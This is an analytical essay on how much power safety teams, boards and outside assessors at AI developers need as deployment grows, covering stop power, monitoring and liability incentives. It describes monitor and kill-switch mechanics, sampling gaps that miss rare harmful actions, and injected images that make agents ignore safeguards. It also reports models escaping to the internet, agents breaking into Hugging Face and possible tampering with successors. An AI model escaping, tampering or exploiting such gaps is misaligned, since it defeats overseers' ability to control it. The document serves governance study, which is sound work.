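# How far oversight authority over AI developers should grow as deployment scales

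## What internal oversight authority is, and what growing deployment means

Internal oversight authority is the power of people and bodies within an AI company to see, delay, change or stop what the company does with its AI systems. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large AI models, sell access to them and use them in their own research. They also employ people who test models for dangerous abilities, review release plans and report to the directors. Unlike a regulator's authority, which comes from law, internal authority comes from the company, which can usually take it back.

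Much of this authority rests on safety frameworks, documents in which developers publish the levels of risk they recognise and the safeguards each level requires. The first appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more made the same promise later. By the end of 2025, twelve had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the texts. Developers revise these documents often. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model came close to the company's critical threshold for cyber capability.

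### The bodies inside a developer

The safety team works closest to the models. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari describes its ordinary tasks. Staff give a model harmful or misleading requests and record whether it refuses. Specialists also do red-teaming, which means trying to get past the model's safeguards with role-play, false instructions and repeated questions. Single questions reveal less than they used to, because a model may answer the opening request properly and then give harmful information after the user gradually shifts the context.

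An internal advisory group of senior staff from several departments reviews the test results and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The group does not normally make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, it makes recommendations that the company's leadership approves or rejects. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has named, often decides, but at Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision.

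In corporate governance, internal audit means a team, independent of senior management, that evaluates whether the company's risk management and controls work and reports directly to the board (Schuett, 2023, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*). This is narrower than the common use of the phrase for any check a company runs on itself. Schuett places internal audit within the Three Lines Model, which is common in banking. The people who build and sell the product form the first line and carry the risk, specialists who support and challenge them form the second, and internal audit is the third. Auditors are separate because a safety team that helps design a safeguard cannot also give the board an independent opinion on it.

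An auditor can examine a model, the systems around it or the decisions about it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish these levels and note that audits of them go out of date at different rates. An audit of a model's refusals loses value quickly because users keep finding new ways around them, while an audit of who may override a safety decision stays valid for longer. According to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), most large technology companies already had audit teams but often didn't make them responsible for auditing AI's risks to society, while research labs still had to set up an audit function.

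The board committee is the highest level, made up of directors who oversee management's safety decisions. A board can usually dismiss the chief executive, so it has more formal power than anyone below it. But it has the least direct knowledge, because it depends on what managers, auditors and safety staff choose or are obliged to pass on.

Some developers have recently added outsiders to their internal oversight. One kind, the embedded assessor, is an evaluator with ongoing access inside the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. Regulators may also have powers of their own.

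### The powers, in rising order

A routine model update shows how these bodies' powers differ. Suppose a developer sells an assistant to several thousand businesses and plans to update the model behind it on Thursday. The customers, price and interface will stay the same. On Monday the safety team finds that, over a long conversation, the new version gives dangerous instructions that the old one refused to give. What happens next depends on which of the following powers an overseer holds.

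| Power | What the overseer can do about the update | What management can still do |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Read the test results before Thursday | Launch without replying |
| To advise | Recommend that customers stay on the old version | Reject the advice and launch |
| To delay | Hold the launch for two weeks of further tests | Launch when the two weeks end |
| To require changes | Allow the launch only with a filter on long conversations | Choose how to build the filter, then launch |
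| To stop a release | Keep the update from customers until the overseer is satisfied | Go on using the update in-house and training its successor |
| To stop training or internal deployment | Halt the successor's training and withdraw the update from the company's own staff | Appeal to whoever can overrule the overseer |

The steps overlap. A delay that the overseer can renew without limit amounts to a stop, and so does a demand for a change that nobody knows how to make. Each step also depends on timely information. A committee with a veto over releases cannot use it if the relevant results arrive after the release.

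Stop power means authority to halt a training run, a release or a running system without the consent of those who want it to continue. Many published promises do not grant this authority. In the December 2025 comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions under which the company would halt deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. These clauses commit the company to stop, but they give no particular body the right to make it stop if the chief executive thinks the conditions haven't been met.

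The technical means of stopping a model are separate from the authority to use them. OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026) describes a central system that tracks the jobs in which the company's researchers run models and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains the mechanism in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job receives an identification number, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before it produces output. The software refuses further requests from a job that Control Room has marked as terminated, and it refuses every request if Control Room itself fails. This speed is useful, but it doesn't help a safety team that lacks permission to decide to intervene.

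### Public release and internal deployment

The company in the example uses the updated model before its customers do, and by Thursday the model may have been writing the company's code for weeks. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models, often unreleased ones, for its own work, and it can begin long before a launch. OpenAI had GPT-4 available in-house for six months before the public could use it (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors*).

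A model used inside the company can differ from the public version in its safeguards, users and permissions. Researchers experiment with variants that no developer would offer to the public because they comply with every request, including harmful ones. Stix and colleagues also say that, if nobody sets limits, a model might receive large amounts of computing power, confidential research, and permission to change the code that trains its successor or the tools that monitor it. They wrote in April 2025, when there was little public evidence of actual practice, and presented much of this as plausible rather than observed.

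OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate precautions. During research, the company confines models to sealed test environments. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on the document, employees can give models in internal deployment access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own training and on live monitoring at that stage.

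Internal deployment is now subject to some governance, which appeared to be absent when Stix and colleagues studied it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to explain how they review safeguards before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". Raj reports that OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

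Gomez and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that external assurance largely did not cover companies' in-house use of models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this gap matters because a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could tamper with its successor well before any release test. Apollo sells evaluations and has since become one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its point about timing still holds, because a veto over a launch has no effect on what the model did in the weeks before.

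### What "scale" can mean

"Scaling" AI deployment can mean any of several changes, which require different things from an overseer.

Reach is the number of people and organisations a system affects. If the developer in the example signs up ten times as many businesses, the same fault in long conversations will harm more people before anyone withdraws the update, even if the model acts no faster and does nothing new.

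Speed of action is how quickly a system does things that matter, compared with how quickly a person can notice and respond. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a network fault to reach the live internet. The company's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026). Eighteen minutes is quick for an organisation but a long time when software can issue many commands a minute, and the responder still had to understand the alert before deciding what to do. Control Room's 35 seconds shorten only the last part of that sequence.

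The number of running systems can grow without any new customers. Stix and colleagues imagine a developer that goes from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions by running copies of its own model. Even if each copy were slow and careful, no safety team could read all their work, so overseers would have to rely on samples or automatic checks.

Interconnection is the degree to which systems depend on one another or on a common part. For example, a retailer's purchasing agent might place orders with a supplier's sales agent, both built on the updated model. If the update makes the model misread a certain kind of contract, both agents will make the same error and neither will catch the other's. A correlated failure occurs when many users or systems fail at once because they share a model or depend on one another. A thousand customers using a thousand unrelated models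 would avoid this risk while having the same combined reach as a thousand customers using one model.

Capability, meaning what a model can do, is a fifth variable, and it can rise while the other four stay the same. In Thursday's launch, the businesses, the number of running copies and the links between them do not change, and the new version may respond no faster than the old one. But it may be able to find a software vulnerability that the old one could not. Deployment can also grow while capability stays the same, as when a company sells a modest model to ten times as many people.

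The distinction matters for the choice of trigger, the measured condition that brings a duty or power into force. A trigger can be a number of users, an amount of revenue, the amount of computing power used in training, or a capability. Nine of the twelve frameworks in the 2025 comparison set capability thresholds. Reach is sometimes considered too. Google DeepMind, for example, lists the scope of a deployment among the factors it weighs when judging whether a risk is acceptable. But if a developer's triggers depend only on capability, its customer base could grow many times over without any internal body gaining a new power or even a new duty to review the deployment.

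The pace of development affects how often overseers must decide, which is separate from how fast a system acts. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. An auditor who reports once a year would give about one opinion for every three releases.

### Three questions

Whether oversight authority should grow with deployment depends first on what "grow" means. A safety team facing ten times as many running systems may need more staff, earlier access to results or better monitoring tools, but it can have all of these while remaining purely advisory. The case for expanding its power, from advising to delaying deployment or from delaying to stopping it, depends on a further claim that the current decision-makers will decide badly or too late as the stakes rise.

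A second question is who should hold the authority. Employees know the systems best, but the company pays them and can dismiss them. Directors have formal power but little time. Outsiders are more independent but tend to see less. When OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors in November 2026, critics told Boise State Public Radio that the access was much narrower than the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed and that it expected to deepen the arrangement. The powers need not all go to one body. In the example, the safety team could have the power to delay Thursday's launch, and the board committee could have the power to cancel it.

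The remaining question is where delegation must stop. Delegated oversight is checking that a public authority leaves to the regulated company or a private body. Developers also delegate checking to software. In the monitoring system that Business Today describes, one layer looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents read the full record and decide whether a human needs to intervene. In Raj's account of Control Room, a monitoring system can itself decide to end a job and send the instruction. These arrangements depend on monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. If monitorability falls, a person who formally holds stop power may never receive the alert that would prompt its use.

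Evidence on these questions is uneven. Theory can show why an overseer with too little information or too close a tie to management will fail, but not how often that happens in AI companies. Other industries have a longer record of regulators leaving safety checks to firms, though few of their products change as quickly. Design studies propose oversight bodies, most of which nobody has yet tried at an AI developer. Company documents and statutes establish who has formal authority to do what, and measurements of deployment show how much there is to oversee. Experiments can test whether a weaker overseer catches a stronger model's errors, but under simpler conditions than those of a working company. Actual cases come closest to testing stop power, but there are few of them, and the public often knows them only from the company's own account. Reports from assessors who have worked inside companies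 therefore carry particular weight, though they cover only what the company let the assessors see.

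## Arguments from reach, speed, number and interconnection

Arguments for giving overseers more power as deployment grows usually start from growth in the number of users, actions per hour, running copies, or institutions that rely on one model. Such growth can show that mistakes will do more harm, but each argument also needs a premise about who would notice a fault and who could act on it in time.

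### Reach

A fault in a model can affect anyone who uses it. If a fault harms one user in a million each week, it harms about one person a week in a product with 1.2 million users and about 1,200 in a product with 1.2 billion. A safety review costs roughly the same for either product. Proponents of the argument from reach conclude that the developer of the larger product should review it more thoroughly and give the reviewers more power to hold it back.

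The premises support thorough review. A million-dollar review costs 83 cents per user for the smaller product and less than a tenth of a cent per user for the larger one. The premises give weaker support for expanding the overseer's power, because the harm from a mistaken hold also grows with reach. Delaying a useful update by two weeks deprives a thousand times as many people of it when the larger product is held. Greater reach is a reason to spend more on getting the decision right, but it doesn't favour holding over launching.

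Users also report faults sooner when a product is widely used. If one in every hundred people harmed reports it, the first report would come after 83 weeks on average for the smaller product and about 14 hours for the larger one. In either case, the fault would have harmed about 100 people by then. If the company then takes two weeks to confirm the fault and withdraw the update, the fault harms about two more people in the smaller product and 2,400 more in the larger one. For faults that users recognise and report, then, reach matters mainly because a slow response harms more people. This supports giving someone inside the company the power to withdraw an update quickly, more than it supports a stronger veto before launch.

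A veto before launch also depends on tests that reveal the fault. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give two examples of failures that look obvious in hindsight but developers missed. The early Bing chatbot known as "Sydney" behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected people to talk to it for more than a few turns. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. A committee with the power to block either launch would have had no test results showing the problem.

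Some harms produce no useful reports. Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, investigators can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. With social media, researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation systems cause, and market pressure has arguably not been enough to make companies put safety first. A product with 1.2 billion users could do this kind of damage for years without its managers seeing clear evidence of it, and they would have little commercial reason to look. In such cases, reach does support giving power to bodies outside the company, starting with the power to obtain data that would show whether the harm exists.

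### Speed and number

The harm a system does before anyone stops it depends on how fast it acts and how long the stop takes:

harm before a stop = actions per hour × hours of delay × average harm per action

The delay in responding to a problem includes the time to notice it, decide what to do and carry out the decision. A group of 30,000 agents that each act once a minute takes 1.8 million actions an hour. Such a group would have taken 540,000 actions in the 18 minutes before a person at OpenAI began to review the September 2026 alert. It would take 17,500 in the 35 seconds that OpenAI's central control system needs to carry out a decision to stop. If the person reviewing the alert had to wait a day for a committee's permission, the agents would take about 43 million actions during that day.

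These numbers are a reason to place the power to stop a system with people or software that can act on it directly. A board cannot meet often enough to use this power itself, however much formal authority it has, but it can decide in advance who may stop which systems and review each use of the power afterward.

The calculation overstates the danger if most actions are harmless or easy to reverse. The delay matters much less if an agent has only drafted 540,000 emails than if it has sent them. A developer could therefore reduce the harm without changing anyone's authority, by making more actions reversible or by requiring approval for the few that can't be reversed.

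Financial markets have already faced automated systems that act faster than their supervisors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times that of the same period on the previous day. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it. Competition had pushed firms to use algorithms much faster than the people overseeing them. One remedy is the circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts trading when prices move too far.

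A market circuit breaker is a narrow power because it halts trading temporarily, under a publicly known condition, and gives nobody the power to close the market permanently. A similar rule could suspend a group of AI agents when its behaviour passes a set limit, then leave a person to decide whether to restart it. Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses of this kind, as well as returning a system to an earlier version of its strategy.

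Automatic stops also cause problems at this scale. If a monitor wrongly flags only one action in a million, 30,000 agents will trigger almost two false alarms an hour. A company that shut down every agent each time would soon raise the limit or switch the monitor off. Each stop therefore has to affect so little, perhaps a single agent or job, that the company can tolerate frequent mistakes.

A person with the power to stop a system may also fail to use it. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated US missile defence system shot down a British aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people aboard. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it. A minute was long enough to press a button, but perhaps not to independently assess what the system had detected. More authority would not have helped the operators without better information or a greater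 willingness to doubt the system.

More agents also produce more work to check. If a reviewer needs ten seconds per action, checking all 1.8 million actions an hour would take 5,000 people working at all times. Sampling one action in a thousand would take only five. But if a fault shows up in 100 actions, the sample has about a one in ten chance of including any of them. If it shows up in 1,000 actions, the chance rises to 63%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch common faults but miss rare ones, including an agent that does something seriously harmful once.

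Automatic monitoring can cover the rest if it works well enough. If it doesn't, the argument from number supports authority to limit how many agents run at once. Hammond and colleagues raise the possibility of limiting the number of agents that interact in the most important systems, by technical restrictions or by charging for use as cities charge for congestion. Inside a developer, the safety team could hold the same kind of power. For example, it might allow 3,000 agents until it has shown that its monitors can handle 30,000. This would keep deployment from growing faster than the capacity to oversee it, without giving the team a veto over the project.

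### Interconnection

Interconnection can make failures happen together even when it leaves their average number unchanged. Suppose 1,000 institutions each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, so the expected number of failures is ten. If they fail independently, between two and twenty will fail in almost every year, and the chance that all of them fail in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. Now suppose they all rely on one model and fail only when it does. The expected number is still ten, but each year there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail at once and a 99% chance that none do.

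The case for more oversight of the shared model also depends on simultaneous failures doing extra damage. This is plausible for hospitals. If ten lose a vital system, others can take their patients, but if 1,000 lose it, there may be nowhere to send them. Suppose damage rises with the square of the number of failures in a year. On average, independent failures then cause about 110 units of damage a year, and failures from the shared fault cause 10,000. The shared model would have to be about 90 times as reliable as the separate ones to do no more damage. If damage rises only in proportion to the number of failures, the shared model is preferable even if it is only slightly more reliable. The square is an arbitrary choice, and the true relationship will differ between hospitals, lenders and shops.

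Research on finance gives some support to the assumption of extra damage, though not for every kind of connection. *Systemic risk prevention policies targeting systemically important banks* describes how the views that some banks are "too big to fail" or "too interconnected to fail" have both led to calls for closer supervision of individual banks. For insurance, *A simulation of the insurance industry* cites a stress test in which the default of one large reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, did very limited damage to the US market. It also cites more cautious researchers, who point out that reinsurers insuring one another once nearly caused a meltdown of the insurance system.

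Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's crop if every field contains the same plant. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, so a mistake in the list can affect both hires. If the algorithm ranked the best candidate fifth, for example, neither firm will hire that person, whereas a second, independent ranking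 might have corrected the error.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than human evaluators that two competing firms will both adopt, even though they would make better hires overall if neither did. One condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that a firm hiring second does better when its competitor used a less accurate ranking. Each firm gains by adopting the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so neither has a reason to return to human evaluators.

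The proof covers a particular range of accuracy. An algorithm that ranked everyone correctly would produce the best possible hires for both firms, so the loss disappears as the algorithm approaches perfection. The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk, but leaves other models of monoculture open. The theoretical case that monoculture can do harm is therefore stronger than the case that it does great harm. For the question of oversight authority, the more useful result is that customers cannot be relied on to correct the problem, because each is choosing sensibly.

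**Whether shared models fail together.** *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether systems built from the same parts fail the same people, an effect it calls outcome homogenisation. Its measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. For example, if two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, independence would leave 1% rejected by both. If 3% are rejected by both, the measure is three.

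The researchers first trained models on German credit records and US census data. The models for different tasks learned either from the same records or from separate records drawn from the same source. Models that shared training records generally failed the same people more often. Average error rates were almost identical in the two conditions, so a developer that looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference. Failures were also more concentrated on particular individuals than on racial groups, so a standard check for group bias could have missed this pattern too.

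The results for shared foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks, were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Contrary to what they had expected, systems trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than those built on a shared foundation model. The researchers suggest that the foundation model's much broader training data kept the systems from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs. In both image and text tasks, systems made by training only a simple classifier on top of an unchanged foundation model failed together more than systems made by retraining the whole model.

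The experiments used simple tasks and models that are small by current standards, but they are evidence against assuming that 1,000 customers of one model form a single point of failure. The customers may lie anywhere between the two cases in the calculation above, and someone has to measure where. A single lender cannot measure this, because it requires records of how several lenders treated the same person.

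Connected systems can also pass errors to one another. Hammond and colleagues had a model rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then tested whether a reader model could still answer factual questions about them. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at the start to below 60% by the eighth rewrite. The experiment used GPT-3.5, an old model, so the rate of decline is weak evidence about present systems. But with any model, each rewrite could look acceptable on its own, and a test of only one would miss the accumulated error.

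Deliberate attacks can spread the same way. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which one manipulated image caused an agent to ignore its safeguards and pass the image on during ordinary exchanges with other agents. The number of steps needed to compromise a network of up to a million agents grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, for instance, 20 steps would be enough for a million agents and 30 for a billion. An overseer who waited to see whether the problem was serious would see most of the network compromised in the last few steps.

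The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part quickly affects the next. On his account, small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and safety devices can make matters worse because they add parts that may interact. Researchers at Berkeley later studied organisations that seemed to avoid catastrophe under these conditions, including air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers. Their work weakens the claim that such accidents are inevitable, but Perrow's argument is still a reason not to assume that another layer of review always makes a system safer.

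An internal safety team can test its own company's model, but it cannot see which other models a hospital uses or how a competitor's agents will respond. Bank regulation has long had this problem. *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Regulating Systemic Risk* explains that one form of regulation examines a single bank in detail, while another looks at all the banks together in less detail. Examining one bank in isolation makes it difficult to study risks to the whole system.

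Incentives, like information, are a reason to place some authority outside the company. If too many hospitals depend on one model, the remedy may be for some of them to buy a different one. A developer's safety team is unlikely to have the authority to send customers to a competitor, and the developer has little reason to grant it. Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to do too little about such risks because each would bear the cost of precautions that mostly benefit others. Developers may also be unwilling to test their agents together if doing so reveals commercial secrets. Interconnection is therefore the clearest argument for oversight power outside the company. That power could start with a duty to disclose which important services depend on which models, since a regulator without this information has no sound basis for setting limits.

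Interconnection also makes the power to stop a model more dangerous to use. If 1,000 institutions rely on one model, switching it off without warning causes the failure the overseer is trying to prevent. An overseer will need milder options, such as returning customers to the previous version. Developers can also reduce the risk from interconnection themselves by staggering updates. If a developer updates the institutions in ten groups of 100, a week apart, a fault that becomes apparent within a week will affect 100 of them instead of 1,000.

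### Whether danger follows reach or capability

Oversight based on any of the arguments so far could miss a developer's most dangerous model, because that model may have no users. If authority depends on reach, an unreleased model that can find serious software vulnerabilities will receive less oversight than a popular homework assistant.

The number of users can be a poor guide to the risk of misuse. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a dangerous model to attempt a major attack. With 1,000 users, there is about a 1% chance that at least one such person is among them. With 500,000 users, the chance is above 99%. Growth from there to 1.2 billion users adds many more potential attackers but hardly changes the chance that there is at least one. If one attack is enough to cause a disaster, a trigger for stronger oversight set at 100 million users would come far too late.

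Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, argue that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise mainly from deployment, so how fast developers improve their models is not directly relevant to AI's effects. They also doubt that a badly behaved system would reach a position where it could do great harm, because an organisation would first try it on less important tasks. A system that took instructions too literally or lacked common sense would fail at those tasks, and the organisation would not give it more important ones.

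This account is reasonable for a hospital adopting software but fits internal deployment less well, because a developer can give a new model access to its own code and computers without waiting for a cautious customer. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without first having to earn any outside organisation's trust. The calculation for speed also applies inside a developer, even if its agents have no customers.

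Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of the objection in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They agree that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. But they doubt that controlling releases will offer lasting protection, because openly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. They favour investing in resilience instead, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their examples include better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and help with cybersecurity for schools and hospitals.

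Their point limits what any one developer's overseers can achieve against misuse. If a competitor will release a similar model in four months, a veto delays misuse by four months, which is valuable only if defenders use the time. The point applies less to harm from a developer's own agents. When a company stops an agent that is tampering with its internal systems, it prevents that damage regardless of what competitors release.

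Reach still matters for harms that need little capability. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the health software company Epic supplied to hospitals. It appeared accurate in the company's own tests, but in practice it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that in real use would often come too late to help. A threshold for dangerous capabilities would not have covered this tool, though each additional hospital that relied on it put more patients at risk.

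Capability is therefore the better basis for authority over training, internal deployment and the decision to release, when there are few users or none. Powers that follow release, such as demanding data about harm or withdrawing an update, are better justified by reach.

### Slow adoption and staged release

Even if deployment creates new risks, existing institutions may have time to deal with them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that electricity took nearly 40 years after the first central power station opened to show up in productivity figures, because factories had to reorganise around it. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Medicine and other high-risk fields already have regulators who can slow adoption further. On this view, the developer's overseers don't need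 much new authority, because hospitals, banks and their regulators will control how the technology is used.

The survey is now two years old, and it describes the rate of adoption as something to keep watching. It accepts that safety regulation would be harder if adoption became too fast for regulators to intervene. Even if a product takes years to reach 1.2 billion people, its developer can then send all of them a new model on the same day. Slow adoption therefore gives institutions time to prepare for AI in general, but much less time to examine a particular update.

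Kapoor and Narayanan also object to how governments might use stronger powers. In their later essay, they call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts before there is evidence of harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. More extraordinary interventions need stronger justification. Licensing every new model would need a strong justification by this standard, while a law giving a regulator access to records after a serious incident would need a much weaker one. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stress that institutions will have to respond quickly to effects that nobody can predict, which is a reason to give regulators good information.

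Staged release is a more modest alternative to new authority. The developer gives an update to a small share of users, looks for problems and then expands access. This works well for common faults. If a product has 1.2 billion users and an update goes to 1% of them for two weeks, a fault that harms one user in 10,000 each week will harm about 1,200 people a week. If one in a hundred of them reports it, the developer will receive about 12 reports a week and can withdraw the update before the other 99% of users receive it.

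The same procedure will probably miss the rarer fault from the beginning of this section, which harms one user in a million. That fault would affect 12 people a week in the first stage, and the chance of at least one report in two weeks would be about 21%. Staged release may also miss failures that appear only when large numbers of agents interact, since the first stage does not contain enough of them. It also does not address a model that the company is already using internally.

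Even where staged release works, it depends on someone having the authority to keep the update at 1% of users when the results are unclear and the sales team wants to move to 10%. If the manager responsible for the launch makes that decision alone, the stages only slow the launch down. A safety team that can refuse to move to the next stage has the power to delay the launch, and using that power is less disruptive than a full stop because a small share of users already has the update and the rest can keep the old version.

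## Arguments about how far oversight power can be delegated

The company that builds a model usually knows it best and can stop it fastest, which is the main reason to leave oversight power inside the company. But the company also profits from releasing the model. Private assessors, governments and AI systems that check other AI systems could each hold some of the power instead. They also have weaknesses, several of which get worse as models become more capable.

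### The company

Whoever holds oversight power will depend on developers for information. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect the public to keep relying on large developers to learn what the newest models can do, even under strict regulation and with many more independent testers. Companies can also act without waiting for a law, and Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, includes slowing development among the steps a developer could take alone. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined OpenAI's safety and security committee in September 2026.

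The argument against relying on the company is that it may have too little to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows why the threat of a lawsuit may not make a firm careful enough. A firm cannot pay more than it owns, so it treats any liability above its assets as a loss equal to its assets. For example, the threat of a lawsuit gives someone with $30,000 no more reason to avoid causing $100,000 of damage than to avoid causing $30,000.

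In Shavell's model, an activity has a benefit *b*, precautions that cost *x*, and a probability *p* of causing harm *h*. It is worthwhile for society only if

b > x + p × h

A firm whose assets *y* are smaller than the harm, and which cares only about its average financial result, goes ahead whenever

b > x + p × y

Suppose an AI developer worth $100 billion can gain $2 billion by releasing a model, and the release has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. For simplicity, this example ignores the cost of precautions and treats the developer's gain as the whole benefit to society.

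| Billions of dollars | Harm of 50 | Harm of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from release | 2 | 2 |
| Society's expected loss | 0.5 | 10 |
| Developer's expected loss | 0.5 | 1 |
| Society's net result | +1.5 | −8 |
| Developer's net result | +1.5 | +1 |

If a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm, the developer and society both favour release. If the possible harm is $1,000 billion, society expects to lose $10 billion, but the developer still releases the model because it expects to lose only $1 billion. Society should refuse release once the possible harm passes $200 billion, but the developer would release the model however large the harm, because its own expected loss never exceeds $1 billion.

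The developer also has too little reason to pay for safeguards. Halving the chance of the $1,000 billion harm is worth $5 billion to society but only $500 million to the developer, so the developer would turn down an $800 million safeguard that did this. Shavell finds that a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it failed to take proper care, reduces this problem. If courts treated the safeguard as proper care, the developer would buy it, because doing so would remove its entire $1 billion expected liability. But the developer would then owe nothing for any harm that still occurred, so it would have even less reason to call off the release.

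Growing capability makes the conflict worse if the possible harm rises faster than the developer's wealth. A 1% chance of losing everything outweighs a $2 billion gain only if the developer is worth more than $200 billion. For the worst outcomes, no amount of wealth would be enough. After a catastrophic loss of control over AI, there might be no court to award damages. Christiano's rough, subjective estimate of the risk of such a loss is 4% within a year and 15% within three years.

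One of Shavell's remedies is compulsory insurance, which makes the developer pay for the expected harm in advance. A fair premium against the $1,000 billion harm would be $10 billion, so the developer would abandon the release. However, the insurer would need to be able to pay $1,000 billion, or it would have the same problem as the developer. It would also need to see how careful the developer was, since insurance otherwise weakens the incentive to take care. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also considers requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets before they may operate. This could exclude a smaller company that would have been willing to pay for the expected harm.

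Someone with a veto could instead block the release before any harm occurs. Whether an employee can do this depends on how the company rewards them. Suppose a safety committee has an absolute veto and perfect information, and its members together own 0.1% of the company. They stand to gain $2 million from the release, against an expected loss of $1 million, so they approve it for the same reason the company does. The veto changes the outcome only if the people holding it count the harm to everyone else and do not lose money or their jobs by refusing. They also need a reason to approve releases that benefit society. A committee held responsible only for accidents would also block the release with the $50 billion harm, although society gains from it.

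*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) identified a conflict of interest in OpenAI's arrangements at the time. The chief executive chose the members of the internal safety advisory group, and the board relied on that group for the information it needed to check the chief executive. Caputo proposed copying the protections of American independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The board would approve appointments, management would not be able to dismiss safety staff at will, and a separate fund would pay them whether or not the company grew. Caputo accepted that these protections would slow decisions and cost money, and still thought outside regulation was necessary.

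A company can also take back the protections it grants. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI is an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, so it has a reason to stress these retreats. But by the calculation above, even an honest company has a motive to weaken a veto as the profits from release grow. Christiano, who now helps oversee one developer from within, wants the rest of the world to judge all developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

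### Private assessors

A private assessor can do this verification without sharing in the $2 billion gain. Private bodies can also pay for scarce expertise. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) says that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and that Congress does not let civil servants earn that much.

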